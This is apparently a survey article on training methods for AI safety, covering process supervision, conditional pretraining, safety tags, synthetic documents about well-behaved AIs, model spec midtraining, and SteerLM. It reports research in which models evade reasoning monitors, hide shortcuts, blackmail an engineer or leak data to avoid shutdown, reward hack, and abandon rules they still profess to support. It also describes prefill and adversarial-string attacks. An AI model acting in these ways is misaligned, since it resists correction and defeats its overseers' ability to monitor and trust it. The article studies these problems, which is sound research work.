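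Marking steps for correctness puts a different pressure on the model than Google's penalty did. Google penalised reasoning that revealed a shortcut, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A PRM for mathematics scores each line on whether it follows from the ones before. Leaving out a step helps the model less there, because the written lines are the solution and a missing one leaves a gap. A PRM also may not mark all of the model's reasoning. Lightman and colleagues' labellers read the solution, which in 2023 was all the reasoning the model wrote. Current reasoning models usually think at length before writing an answer, and a developer can have a PRM mark the answer without marking the reasoning that came before it.

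The two pressures can still overlap. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to reject steps that were "incorrect or unreasonable", which would presumably include "I'll just guess 14 and work backwards". A model trained on such labels might stop guessing, or it might guess without writing it down and then produce a derivation that could be correct in every line. Uesato and colleagues measured whether written steps were valid, not whether they reflected how the model had reached its answer, so their low rates of bad reasoning can't rule this out.

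Google has responded by keeping some signals out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company as saying "we avoid training directly against our monitors", the programs that read the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Google counts this monitoring among its most effective techniques and urges other developers to protect it. The policy doesn't forbid marking a proof for correctness, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 argument that the main safety benefit of process supervision was that it directly rewarded the chain of thought. Mowshowitz thinks accidental training pressure has not yet seriously damaged monitoring. He also reports that Argon can often evade monitoring when given a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

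## Pretraining with human feedback, from 2023

In pretraining with human feedback, a developer scores the training text by how well it fits human preferences and uses those scores from the start of pretraining. RLHF, debate and process supervision begin later, with a model that has already learned to imitate internet text, including insults, private addresses and buggy code. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether developers could avoid teaching a model to produce such text during pretraining.

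Korbak and colleagues wanted to keep bad text in the pretraining data and label it as bad, because they saw problems with both of the usual remedies. Fine-tuning comes late, and large models tend to retain what they learned in pretraining. Removing all the bad text beforehand leaves a model with less to learn from, and less varied data can also make it less robust.

### Five ways to use a score

Programs, rather than people, scored the training text, one sentence or line of code at a time. Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, scored toxicity. Another program looked for personal data such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and a third counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide. The human preferences were therefore narrow ones that a program could already check.

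Writing *R* for the score of a sentence or line, with higher scores for better text, the five methods were:

- Filtering drops every document whose average score falls below a threshold, then goes over the remaining documents several times to use up the training budget.
- Conditional training uses two control tokens, "good" for each sentence or line where *R* reaches a threshold and "bad" for the rest.
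- Unlikelihood training treats good text normally. For each token of bad text, it maximises α log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability, so the model learns to make that token less likely.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-probability of each sentence or line by exp(*R*/β), so that better text counts for more.
- Advantage-weighted regression uses exp((*R* − *V*)/β) instead, where *V* is the model's own estimate of the score. Text counts for more if it turns out better than the model expected.

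Korbak and colleagues compared all five with ordinary pretraining. Every model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They then drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and scored them with the same programs. As a rough test of capability, they measured how far each model's probabilities were from GPT-3's.

Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off between preference scores and closeness to GPT-3. In all three tasks, no other method beat it on both. The average chance of toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, fell thirteenfold, from 0.0141 for the ordinary model's samples to 0.0011 for the conditional model's.

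Filtering was competitive and scored best on code style, but it also took the models furthest from GPT-3 on the code and personal data tasks. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for the other two tasks. Reward-weighted regression should in theory lead to the same form of distribution as RLHF, but in practice both kinds of weighted regression barely improved the scores and made the models less capable.

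Conditional training came closest to ordinary pretraining on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and slightly beat it at predicting the last word of a passage. But on HumanEval, which checks whether a model's code works, conditional training did no better than filtering or weighted regression.

The team also tested the models on prompts that InstructGPT wrote to provoke bad output. The prompts that worked became examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the conditional models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal data, but their scores got worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

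Because training and testing used the same programs, the tests could miss those programs' mistakes. A toxic sentence that Detoxify misjudged as harmless could have been labeled "good" in training, and similar sentences would have counted as harmless in the test.

### Feedback throughout, or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues tested whether early feedback mattered by taking ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and applying feedback for the rest. The model with feedback throughout training produced 1.3 items of personal data per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 when feedback covered only the last half and 2.3 when it covered only the last tenth. Under attack, the model with feedback throughout took ten rounds to behave as badly as a model given feedback only late in training did after one.

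The team's explanation was that it is easier to learn good behaviour from scratch than to forget bad behaviour. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models that started using feedback later also saw less scored text. The results still seriously challenge the usual practice of adding feedback only during fine-tuning. Even using feedback for the last tenth of training is more than usual, since fine-tuning took between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget in the earlier work that Korbak and colleagues cite.

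The models that received feedback only during fine-tuning were trained with the same five methods, not with RLHF. The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it performed worse than supervised fine-tuning. It is therefore still unclear how conditional pretraining compares with well-tuned RLHF.

The researchers also did not build an assistant. A label can only select behaviour that already appears in the text, and few web pages show an assistant carefully following instructions. The team thought the method was unlikely to be as sample-efficient as RLHF for making something like ChatGPT, but hoped that better pretraining would reduce the amount of RLHF needed.

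The "bad" label also gives users a way to request bad text. The team found that its models tended to write toxic text under that label, even though it covered many harmless sentences because only about the safest 5% received the "good" label. A developer could delete the "bad" label before releasing the model, but someone with access to the weights might be able to recover it.

### Google's labels

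Google soon used a similar method in PaLM 2, the language model it announced in May 2023. The model had control tokens for adjusting the toxicity of its output, according to Synced's *Google's PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family's Research Advances*. Korbak and colleagues describe PaLM 2 as follow-up work and note that Google got good results by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data, so a developer may not need to score all of it.

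Google seems to have kept using the technique. *Gemini 2.5*, a 2025 technical report, lists "conditional pre-training" among the company's safety methods, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* from November 2025. The name matches the technique, but the Gemini 2.5 report never explains the conditional part, although it describes Google's data filtering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at some length. Neither document reveals what Google labelled, how much of the data carried labels, or whether the labels helped.

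So Google probably still used some form of conditional pretraining in late 2025. If so, the method is closer to regular use in a leading developer's main models than debate appears to be from the public record.

### Tags for harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried labels on a larger model along with several other changes to the data. Their SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters. The team scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used the scores in four ways:

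- Another model rewrote moderately harmful text to add context and explain the dangers. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a parent's conversation with a child about racism.
- The worst text became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
- The same material also became educational articles about ethics.
- In harmful passages, the team inserted a warning tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length.

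The warning tag is also useful during generation. A decoding method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations at each step and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next. It discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, then picks the most natural continuations from the rest. Korbak and colleagues had instead prompted their models for good text.

After pretraining, every model went through instruction tuning that included examples of refusing harmful requests. All of them then refused almost every harmful request in the standard tests. The team next fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems that DeepMind had used to study process supervision. Although these problems are harmless, fine-tuning on them undid much of the ordinary model's safety training.

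| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With articles about ethics added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | 8.4% |

The other data changes cut the rate by 18.8 percentage points, and it fell a further 11.6 points with the tags. Part of the second drop may come from SafeBeam, which only works with tags, rather than from any lasting effect of the tags on what the model learned. Training on only the safest text gave worse results, which supports Korbak and colleagues' decision to keep bad text in the data.

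Maini and colleagues also tested whether the tags had to be used in pretraining. When they used tags only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after training on mathematics, compared with about 8% when they used tags in pretraining. They describe the first model's pretraining as "standard", which suggests that it also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the ethics articles. If so, the gap overstates how much the timing of the tags matters.

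*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested the same set of methods at different starting points. With ordinary decoding, models were safest when developers introduced the methods partway through pretraining, but with SafeBeam it was best to start at the beginning.

### Verdicts after the text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) moved the label to the end of the text it describes. They split each document into segments of about 100 words and used a small classifier to add a label after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe label, they also inserted the marker that ends a document, to teach the model to stop there. They added the same kind of label to the fine-tuning data. As it writes, the resulting model regularly stops to label the text it has just generated.

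They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with verdicts on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and compared it with one trained without them. Both refused direct harmful requests. The model with verdicts held up better when an attacker wrote the first words of a compliant answer for it, searched for a string of text that would break its refusals, or fine-tuned it. It also resisted the first two attacks better than SafeLM. The comparison with the model without verdicts is more informative, because SafeLM came from a different training run with different data.

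To show why removing harmful text might not be enough, Li, Tang and colleagues built a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. The only forbidden question is which drug would cause a given harmful effect. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" is allowed, because patients ask about side effects. The team deleted every sentence that went from a harmful effect to a drug, then trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest.

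That model refused direct requests after fine-tuning. But when an attacker supplied the start of its answer, it produced the forbidden information 30.6% of the time, rising to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned the forbidden direction from permitted sentences. Rewriting the forbidden sentences as warnings worked worse than deleting them, with rates of 43.0% before harmless fine-tuning and 62.0% after.

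With verdicts, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2%. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model with verdicts scored 75.0% on those questions. It had verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so its results don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a wordier version. A model reads a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI's behaviour, and writes a reflection on each harmful document and on an equal number of harmless ones. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up only 0.55% of the training mix. They work partly as labels on existing text and partly as new text that shows how the finished assistant should think.

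### Adding text about well-behaved AIs

A developer can also leave existing text unlabelled and add new documents, which can show behaviour that is rare or missing on the web. Recent work on this idea shares Korbak and colleagues' aim of shaping a model before post-training, but it doesn't require a score for each passage or a label when the model writes. People apply their judgement by choosing what the documents should praise.

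*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn how AIs behave from what people write about AIs. Much of that writing, from science fiction to safety research, describes AIs that deceive people or seize power. The team pretrained four models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, on about 550 billion tokens per model. One used ordinary web text, and another used web text with most material about AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

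Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. One question asked the model to imagine designing its own successor and to choose between making it faithful to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned option always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions, and the team wrote none for the second group.

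| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The 6% in the last row matters most, because the first group of questions had an average of more than 2,800 good documents each, which is close to training on the test.

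All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the effect of pretraining clearly survived. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the test was about deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so the ordinary model had little training on what the test measured. The gap might be smaller if post-training also covered deception and power-seeking.

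Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already been trained on clear descriptions of it. This is consistent with the case for keeping bad text in the data, but it complicates the idea that models simply adopt the behaviour described in their training data. Timing also seems to matter, since some models given the bad documents late in training did stay more misaligned.

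Good documents also worked when the team added them only in a short extra stage after the rest of pretraining, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout. Adding the documents late makes the method much easier to try because a developer can start from an existing model.

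Adding the good documents reduced average scores on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points. The team trained only one model of each kind, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

A multiple-choice test also measures only what a model predicts an AI assistant would pick, not what the model would do over a long task with access to tools. These models were too weak for such tasks, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. The good documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

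### Documents about the model's own rules

Midtraining is a short, late stage of pretraining that uses selected data. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues used it to teach models about their model spec, a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. They first trained the models on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and explain the reasons for it, then on examples of the right behaviour.

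In its simplest experiment, the team fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on identical chats that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, it had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured affordable art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The chats fitted both explanations, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy learned.

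The next test had higher stakes. A model working as a company's email agent comes across information that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Reading about the spec and then training on examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. The examples were all short conversations without tools, so the effect carried over to a very different situation.

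Fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. Li, Wichers and colleagues see training on the documents as a way to teach good reasoning without training directly on a model's chain of thought, which would help keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring. But with enough reasoning examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so they may add little for a developer that can do a lot of fine-tuning.

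The team also compared ways of writing the spec. When a spec contained only rules, models sometimes misused them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did so in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

Anthropic has disclosed that it uses similar documents in its products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with tests in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that because Claude's safety training was nearly all chat, the model fell back on its pretraining in unfamiliar situations and continued the scenario like a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

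To change those expectations, Anthropic generated documents about the constitution it had written for Claude, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories narrated an AI's thoughts during ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training experimental models on a large set of these documents and stories reduced their blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Turning the documents into chats made them less effective at teaching the constitution.

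Anthropic has applied the techniques in its post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail or similar sabotage in these tests. Those techniques also include better supervised examples and more varied reinforcement learning, so the result isn't due to the documents alone. One small set of chats, in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas, by itself brought the rate of misbehaviour close to zero.

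Google and Anthropic have confirmed using two different methods derived from the idea. Google has disclosed little more than its method's name. Anthropic has published results and described its method, which adds text and doesn't depend on labels.

### What later training can undo

Early training is useful only if its effects survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with small Claude models. Those trained on the constitutional documents behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning and stayed ahead throughout. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning environments rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also promoted. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the documents to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training environments reward it.

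In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training pushes against earlier training. Their models assign crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example decisions. In the first version, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice in every example. The test used new cases where the two conflicted.

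The results at first matched the cheese experiment. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens that included documents about the charter. After the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite case, a model trained on documents about profit went from choosing profit 92% of the time to 46%.

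So few examples could have such a large effect because the other 98% of the fine-tuning data fitted both motives, and only these 164 gave evidence of which one the developer wanted. Real post-training data contains mistakes and badly designed rewards, and some of them will favour a motive the developer didn't intend, in which case early documents would be a weak defence.

A developer who only talked to the two charter-trained models would also have missed the change. When the team asked about the charter, the models' answers showed about equal knowledge of it and support for it, even though one model had stopped following it.

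Baines and colleagues found that rules without examples were also hard to teach. In another experiment, fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Models learned those five perfectly with or without the early documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gains shrank when the documents only described those two rules and no longer demonstrated them. This weakens the hope that a model can learn principles early and apply them to situations nobody thought to demonstrate.

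These experiments used a fictional setting and a short post-training stage, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies may use better methods than those tested. The results are hard to compare with Anthropic's because Anthropic measured broad good behaviour under training that supported it, while Baines and colleagues measured a specific motive under training that was ambiguous about that motive or worked against it.

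Evidence from a leading company's own models is scarce. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, not from reinforcement learning. The team was surprised by this and warned against assuming the same of other models. The finding doesn't show how much pretraining contributed on its own.

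In Baines and colleagues' experiments, the type of post-training also mattered. Using another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks where both motives led to the same choice. The early documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned before answering often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the early documents, and then chose the profitable crew anyway.

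## SteerLM and attribute-conditioned tuning, from 2023

SteerLM fine-tunes a language model so that users can adjust its answers by changing numerical scores for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. Each response in the training data carries these scores, and the finished model takes a set of them along with each question. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA introduced the method in *SteerLM* as an alternative to RLHF. It uses control tokens in post-training, with several graded labels where Korbak and colleagues had used only "good" and "bad".

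### From ratings to a string of numbers

The training has four steps:

1. One model learns to predict scores. Dong and colleagues trained it on Open Assistant, a public set of 48,800 conversations in which volunteers had rated each response. They kept seven of the labels (quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted each to a whole number from 0 to 9.
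2. That model scores all the training data. This included about 349,000 conversations from the dataset Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant, which has comparisons but no scores.
3. A second model learns to write each response, given the question and the response's scores.
4. The second model answers the training prompts again, with the requested quality set to 9. The first model scores these answers, and the second trains on them under the scores they actually received.

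The two models see the same text in a different order. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the response and *v* for the scores written out as text, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P_\theta(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{write}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

Both are ordinary next-token prediction. Step 2 rescores even the responses that people had already rated, because some raters are stricter than others and a single model applies the same standard to every response. In step 4, an answer generated with a requested quality of 9 but scored 5 is used as a training example of quality 5. SteerLM runs this loop once, while Quark repeats a similar one many times.

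NVIDIA's tutorial *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method* gives an example from a later version of SteerLM that scores attributes from 0 to 4. The user asks for a poem about NVIDIA in the style of Shakespeare, and the program adds a line of scores before the model starts writing. The line begins "quality:4,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0" and then scores helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity at 4 each.

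The user steers the answer by editing the numbers, without changing the question. Setting humor to 4 and both complexity and verbosity to 1 should produce a short, plain, funny poem. In Dong and colleagues' test, the model answered "What's a good way to spend a day?" with a list of activities when humor was between 0 and 3. At 6 it added a joke about brushing your teeth, and at 9 it replied, "By spending it with you, of course!"

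### Two selling points and a benchmark

In its launch post, NVIDIA promoted SteerLM as simpler to train than RLHF and adjustable during use. Most of its training uses a fixed set of labelled text, without RLHF's sampling loop. A company could also use one trained model for both a rude character in a game and a formal tutor.

Dong and colleagues also estimated that collecting data for SteerLM would cost about a tenth as much as for RLHF, because raters score each response once instead of comparing it with others. They counted every pair in a ranking as a separate annotation, but InstructGPT's raters ranked all the responses in a single task, so the real saving is probably much smaller.

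The main evaluation used the 80 questions in the Vicuna benchmark. On each question, GPT-4 compared the model's answer with ChatGPT 3.5's and scored both out of 10, for a maximum total of 800 per model.

| Model | Its score | ChatGPT 3.5's score against it | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM 43B | 655.75 | 629.25 | 1,906 |
| Guanaco 65B | 646.25 | 631.25 | 1,648 |
| SteerLM 13B | 634.00 | 617.75 | 1,719 |
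| LLaMA 30B RLHF | 612.75 | 650.25 | 1,219 |

These results are weak evidence about whether SteerLM is better than RLHF. The models differ in size and were built on different pretrained models, and Dong and colleagues did not apply RLHF to their own 43-billion-parameter model. The RLHF model they used for comparison was also weak. It scored 925 in Elo ratings calculated from GPT-4's verdicts, slightly below the 935 for a version of LLaMA 30B with supervised fine-tuning alone.

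Using GPT-4 as the automatic judge is another problem, because it tends to prefer longer answers and SteerLM 43B wrote the longest. Twelve volunteers who ranked answers without knowing which model wrote them also preferred SteerLM 43B to ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco, though by a smaller margin and with overlapping confidence intervals.

Dong and colleagues ran a better test of the method on their own model, changing one component at a time. Fine-tuned on Open Assistant without scores, the model reached 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's total. Adding the volunteers' scores raised this to 96.2%, and training with scores on only the 3,400 responses rated highest for quality raised it to 98.1%. Replacing the volunteers' scores with predicted ones brought it to 102.7%, and adding Anthropic's conversations brought it to 103.7%. Step 4, the only step in which the model learns from its own answers, added the last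 half point.

The scores clearly helped, but the baseline was easy to beat because the unlabelled model had learned to imitate good and bad responses alike. Step 4 added only a small gain, possibly because one round was too few. In Quark, by contrast, fresh samples from the updated model accounted for much of the improvement.

### HelpSteer: ratings made for the purpose

Open Assistant's labels included humour and creativity, which are weak indicators of whether an answer is correct, and its volunteers had contributed few tasks with long source texts, such as summarising a document. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore had about 200 American contractors rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

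They also wanted to keep reward models from mistaking length for quality, so they gave verbosity a score of its own.

This time, every method in the comparison started from the same pretrained model, Llama 2 70B. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, SteerLM scored 7.54. RLHF scored 7.21, DPO 6.94 or 6.98 depending on the data, and supervised fine-tuning 6.29. RLHF took five times as much computing power as SteerLM. In 62.9% of comparisons, volunteers preferred SteerLM's answers to the RLHF model's.

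However, only SteerLM was trained on the new HelpSteer ratings. The RLHF and DPO models were trained on Anthropic's older comparisons or on Open Assistant. When Wang and colleagues left the HelpSteer attributes out of SteerLM's training, its score fell to 6.90, slightly below the 6.98 of the DPO model trained on Open Assistant. SteerLM's lead therefore seems to have come from better data, though the method still cost less than RLHF.

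They also dropped step 4 because it had added little. The model that predicted scores now had an extra layer that returned one number per attribute, instead of writing the scores out as text. This made it a reward model with several outputs, which mattered for NVIDIA's later work.

### What SteerLM 2.0 repairs

The original SteerLM does not directly check whether the model's answers match the requested scores. The model learns to imitate text labelled "verbosity 1", but nothing in step 3 penalises it for writing a long answer when a user requests that score. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SteerLM 2.0, which adds such a check.

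The method starts from the same formula as other control-token methods. Given requested attributes *a*, the ideal probability of response *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to *P(a | x, y) P(y | x)*. The first factor is the chance that the response has the requested scores, which comes from the reward model. Because the reward model returns a single number per attribute, Wang and colleagues spread some probability over the neighbouring scores. The second factor is the response's probability under a fine-tuned model that receives no scores.

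Training then compares this ideal with what the model actually does. The original SteerLM model, *Q′*, writes ten responses to each prompt. Each response gets two weights, one for the ideal and one for the model in training, *Q_θ*:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

Training scales each set of weights to add up to one, then makes a response more likely if its *w* is larger than its *b* and less likely if its *w* is smaller. Dividing by *Q′* corrects for some responses being more likely to be sampled than others.

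Suppose there are only three responses, equally probable under both the ordinary model and *Q′*, with chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of having the requested scores. At the start, *Q_θ* is a copy of *Q′*, so each *b* is one-third. The differences are about +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. Training therefore makes the first response more probable and the third less probable, until the model produces the three in a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1.

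NVIDIA's guide to the method, *SteerLM 2.0*, describes further rounds as optional. Wang and colleagues ran two rounds, each with 20,000 prompts, and drew new responses from the improved model for the second. SteerLM 2.0 is less simple than the original because it needs fresh samples, a reward model and probabilities from two other language models, although the sampling can happen before each round instead of during it.

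### SteerLM 2.0 against DPO and PPO

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 70B. The MT-Bench judge was a newer version of GPT-4, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. TruthfulQA tests whether a model favors true answers over false ones. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, adjusted for length. Arena Hard consists of difficult questions, mostly about coding.

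| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
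| Meta's own Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 0.618 | 34.4 | 41.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 came first on MT-Bench, but Wang and colleagues had used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to keep. On the other three tests, it did no better than supervised fine-tuning. Excluding Meta's model, iterative DPO led on two of them and PPO on the third. Many of the gaps are small, and the margin of error on Arena Hard is more than two points either way.

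The methods also used different data. DPO began with 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, a new set of ratings, and PPO used that dataset's prompts. SteerLM used 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations, which the DPO and PPO models had already trained on before their own stages. The table therefore supports only the conclusion that SteerLM was competitive with the standard methods in NVIDIA's tests and had no general advantage.

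SteerLM 2.0 was designed to follow requested attribute scores more faithfully than the original. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it with one combination of scores, chosen to give good answers, and did not report whether it improved on the original for other combinations.

### NVIDIA moves on

For a while, NVIDIA backed SteerLM in its software and its own models. NeMo-Aligner, the company's open-source post-training toolkit, included SteerLM from its first release in November 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Changelog*. In May 2024, the project's front page, *NeMo Aligner*, listed SteerLM first and offered both SteerLM and RLHF versions of Llama 2 70B. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), the paper on the toolkit, showed that training only a small set of added weights cut the minimum number of GPUs for a 70-billion-parameter SteerLM model from 32 to 8.

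NVIDIA also used SteerLM, along with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, to train the in-house Nemotron models that produced responses for HelpSteer2. For some of those responses, the team requested random combinations of scores to get a wider range of styles.

But RLHF was becoming easier to run. The July 2024 release that added SteerLM 2.0 also made the toolkit's RLHF seven times faster, which weakened SteerLM's first selling point. The December release added REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Later documentation for NVIDIA's *NeMo-Aligner* still covered both versions of SteerLM but described RLHF as "still responsible for most state-of-the-art chat models".

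NVIDIA deprecated the whole toolkit in its April 2025 release and replaced it with NeMo RL. Ecosyste.ms' *nemo-aligner*, a copy of the old project's page, says that active maintenance ended on 15 May 2025 and that NVIDIA used the toolkit to train the Instruct and Reward versions of Nemotron-4 340B, its open model of June 2024. The page doesn't name the algorithm used for Instruct.

The 2026 documentation for NeMo RL covers supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO, reward models, distillation and several newer reinforcement learning algorithms. NVIDIA's list of algorithms does not include SteerLM. The best known of the newer ones is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores several responses to the same prompt against one another. For training Nemotron models, NVIDIA's *Choose an RL Alignment Step* offers DPO, RLVR with GRPO, and RLHF. NVIDIA announced in March 2026 that it had post-trained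 Nemotron 3 Super with NeMo RL.

A developer could still do the main part of SteerLM with NeMo RL, because step 3 is supervised fine-tuning on text that includes scores. The missing entry shows that NVIDIA stopped supporting SteerLM as a separate method, and makes it unlikely that the 2026 Nemotron models use it.

Some reinforcement learning methods still score several qualities at once. In March 2026, NeMo RL gained an algorithm for training on multiple rewards. With this algorithm, the developer decides how to weigh the rewards during training, whereas SteerLM left that choice to the user.

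### The data outlived the method

HelpSteer2 is much smaller than HelpSteer, with 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts, but NVIDIA put far more work into each rating. At least three of about 1,000 annotators rated each response. Their agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. NVIDIA and its contractor raised this to 0.79 by clarifying the instructions and discarding about half of all annotations. Good absolute ratings therefore cost more to collect than Dong and colleagues had suggested in 2023.

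HelpSteer2 produced more accurate reward models than earlier public datasets. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on several datasets and tested how often it picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. It scored 66.1% after training on HelpSteer, 73.9% on Anthropic's comparisons, 79.1% on Open Assistant and 88.8% on HelpSteer2. A 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0%, the highest of any model listed on 12 June 2024.

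Wang and colleagues credit the format of the ratings as well as their quality. Ratings put every response on the same scale, whereas with a reward model trained on comparisons, a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 2 on another.

Those reward models could serve RLHF and DPO just as well as SteerLM. For iterative DPO and PPO, Wang and colleagues combined three of the five scores into one:

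$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

The formula no longer included verbosity and complexity, the two attributes a user would most plausibly want to adjust. NVIDIA later went further and trained a reward model on the helpfulness rating alone, then on pairwise comparisons.

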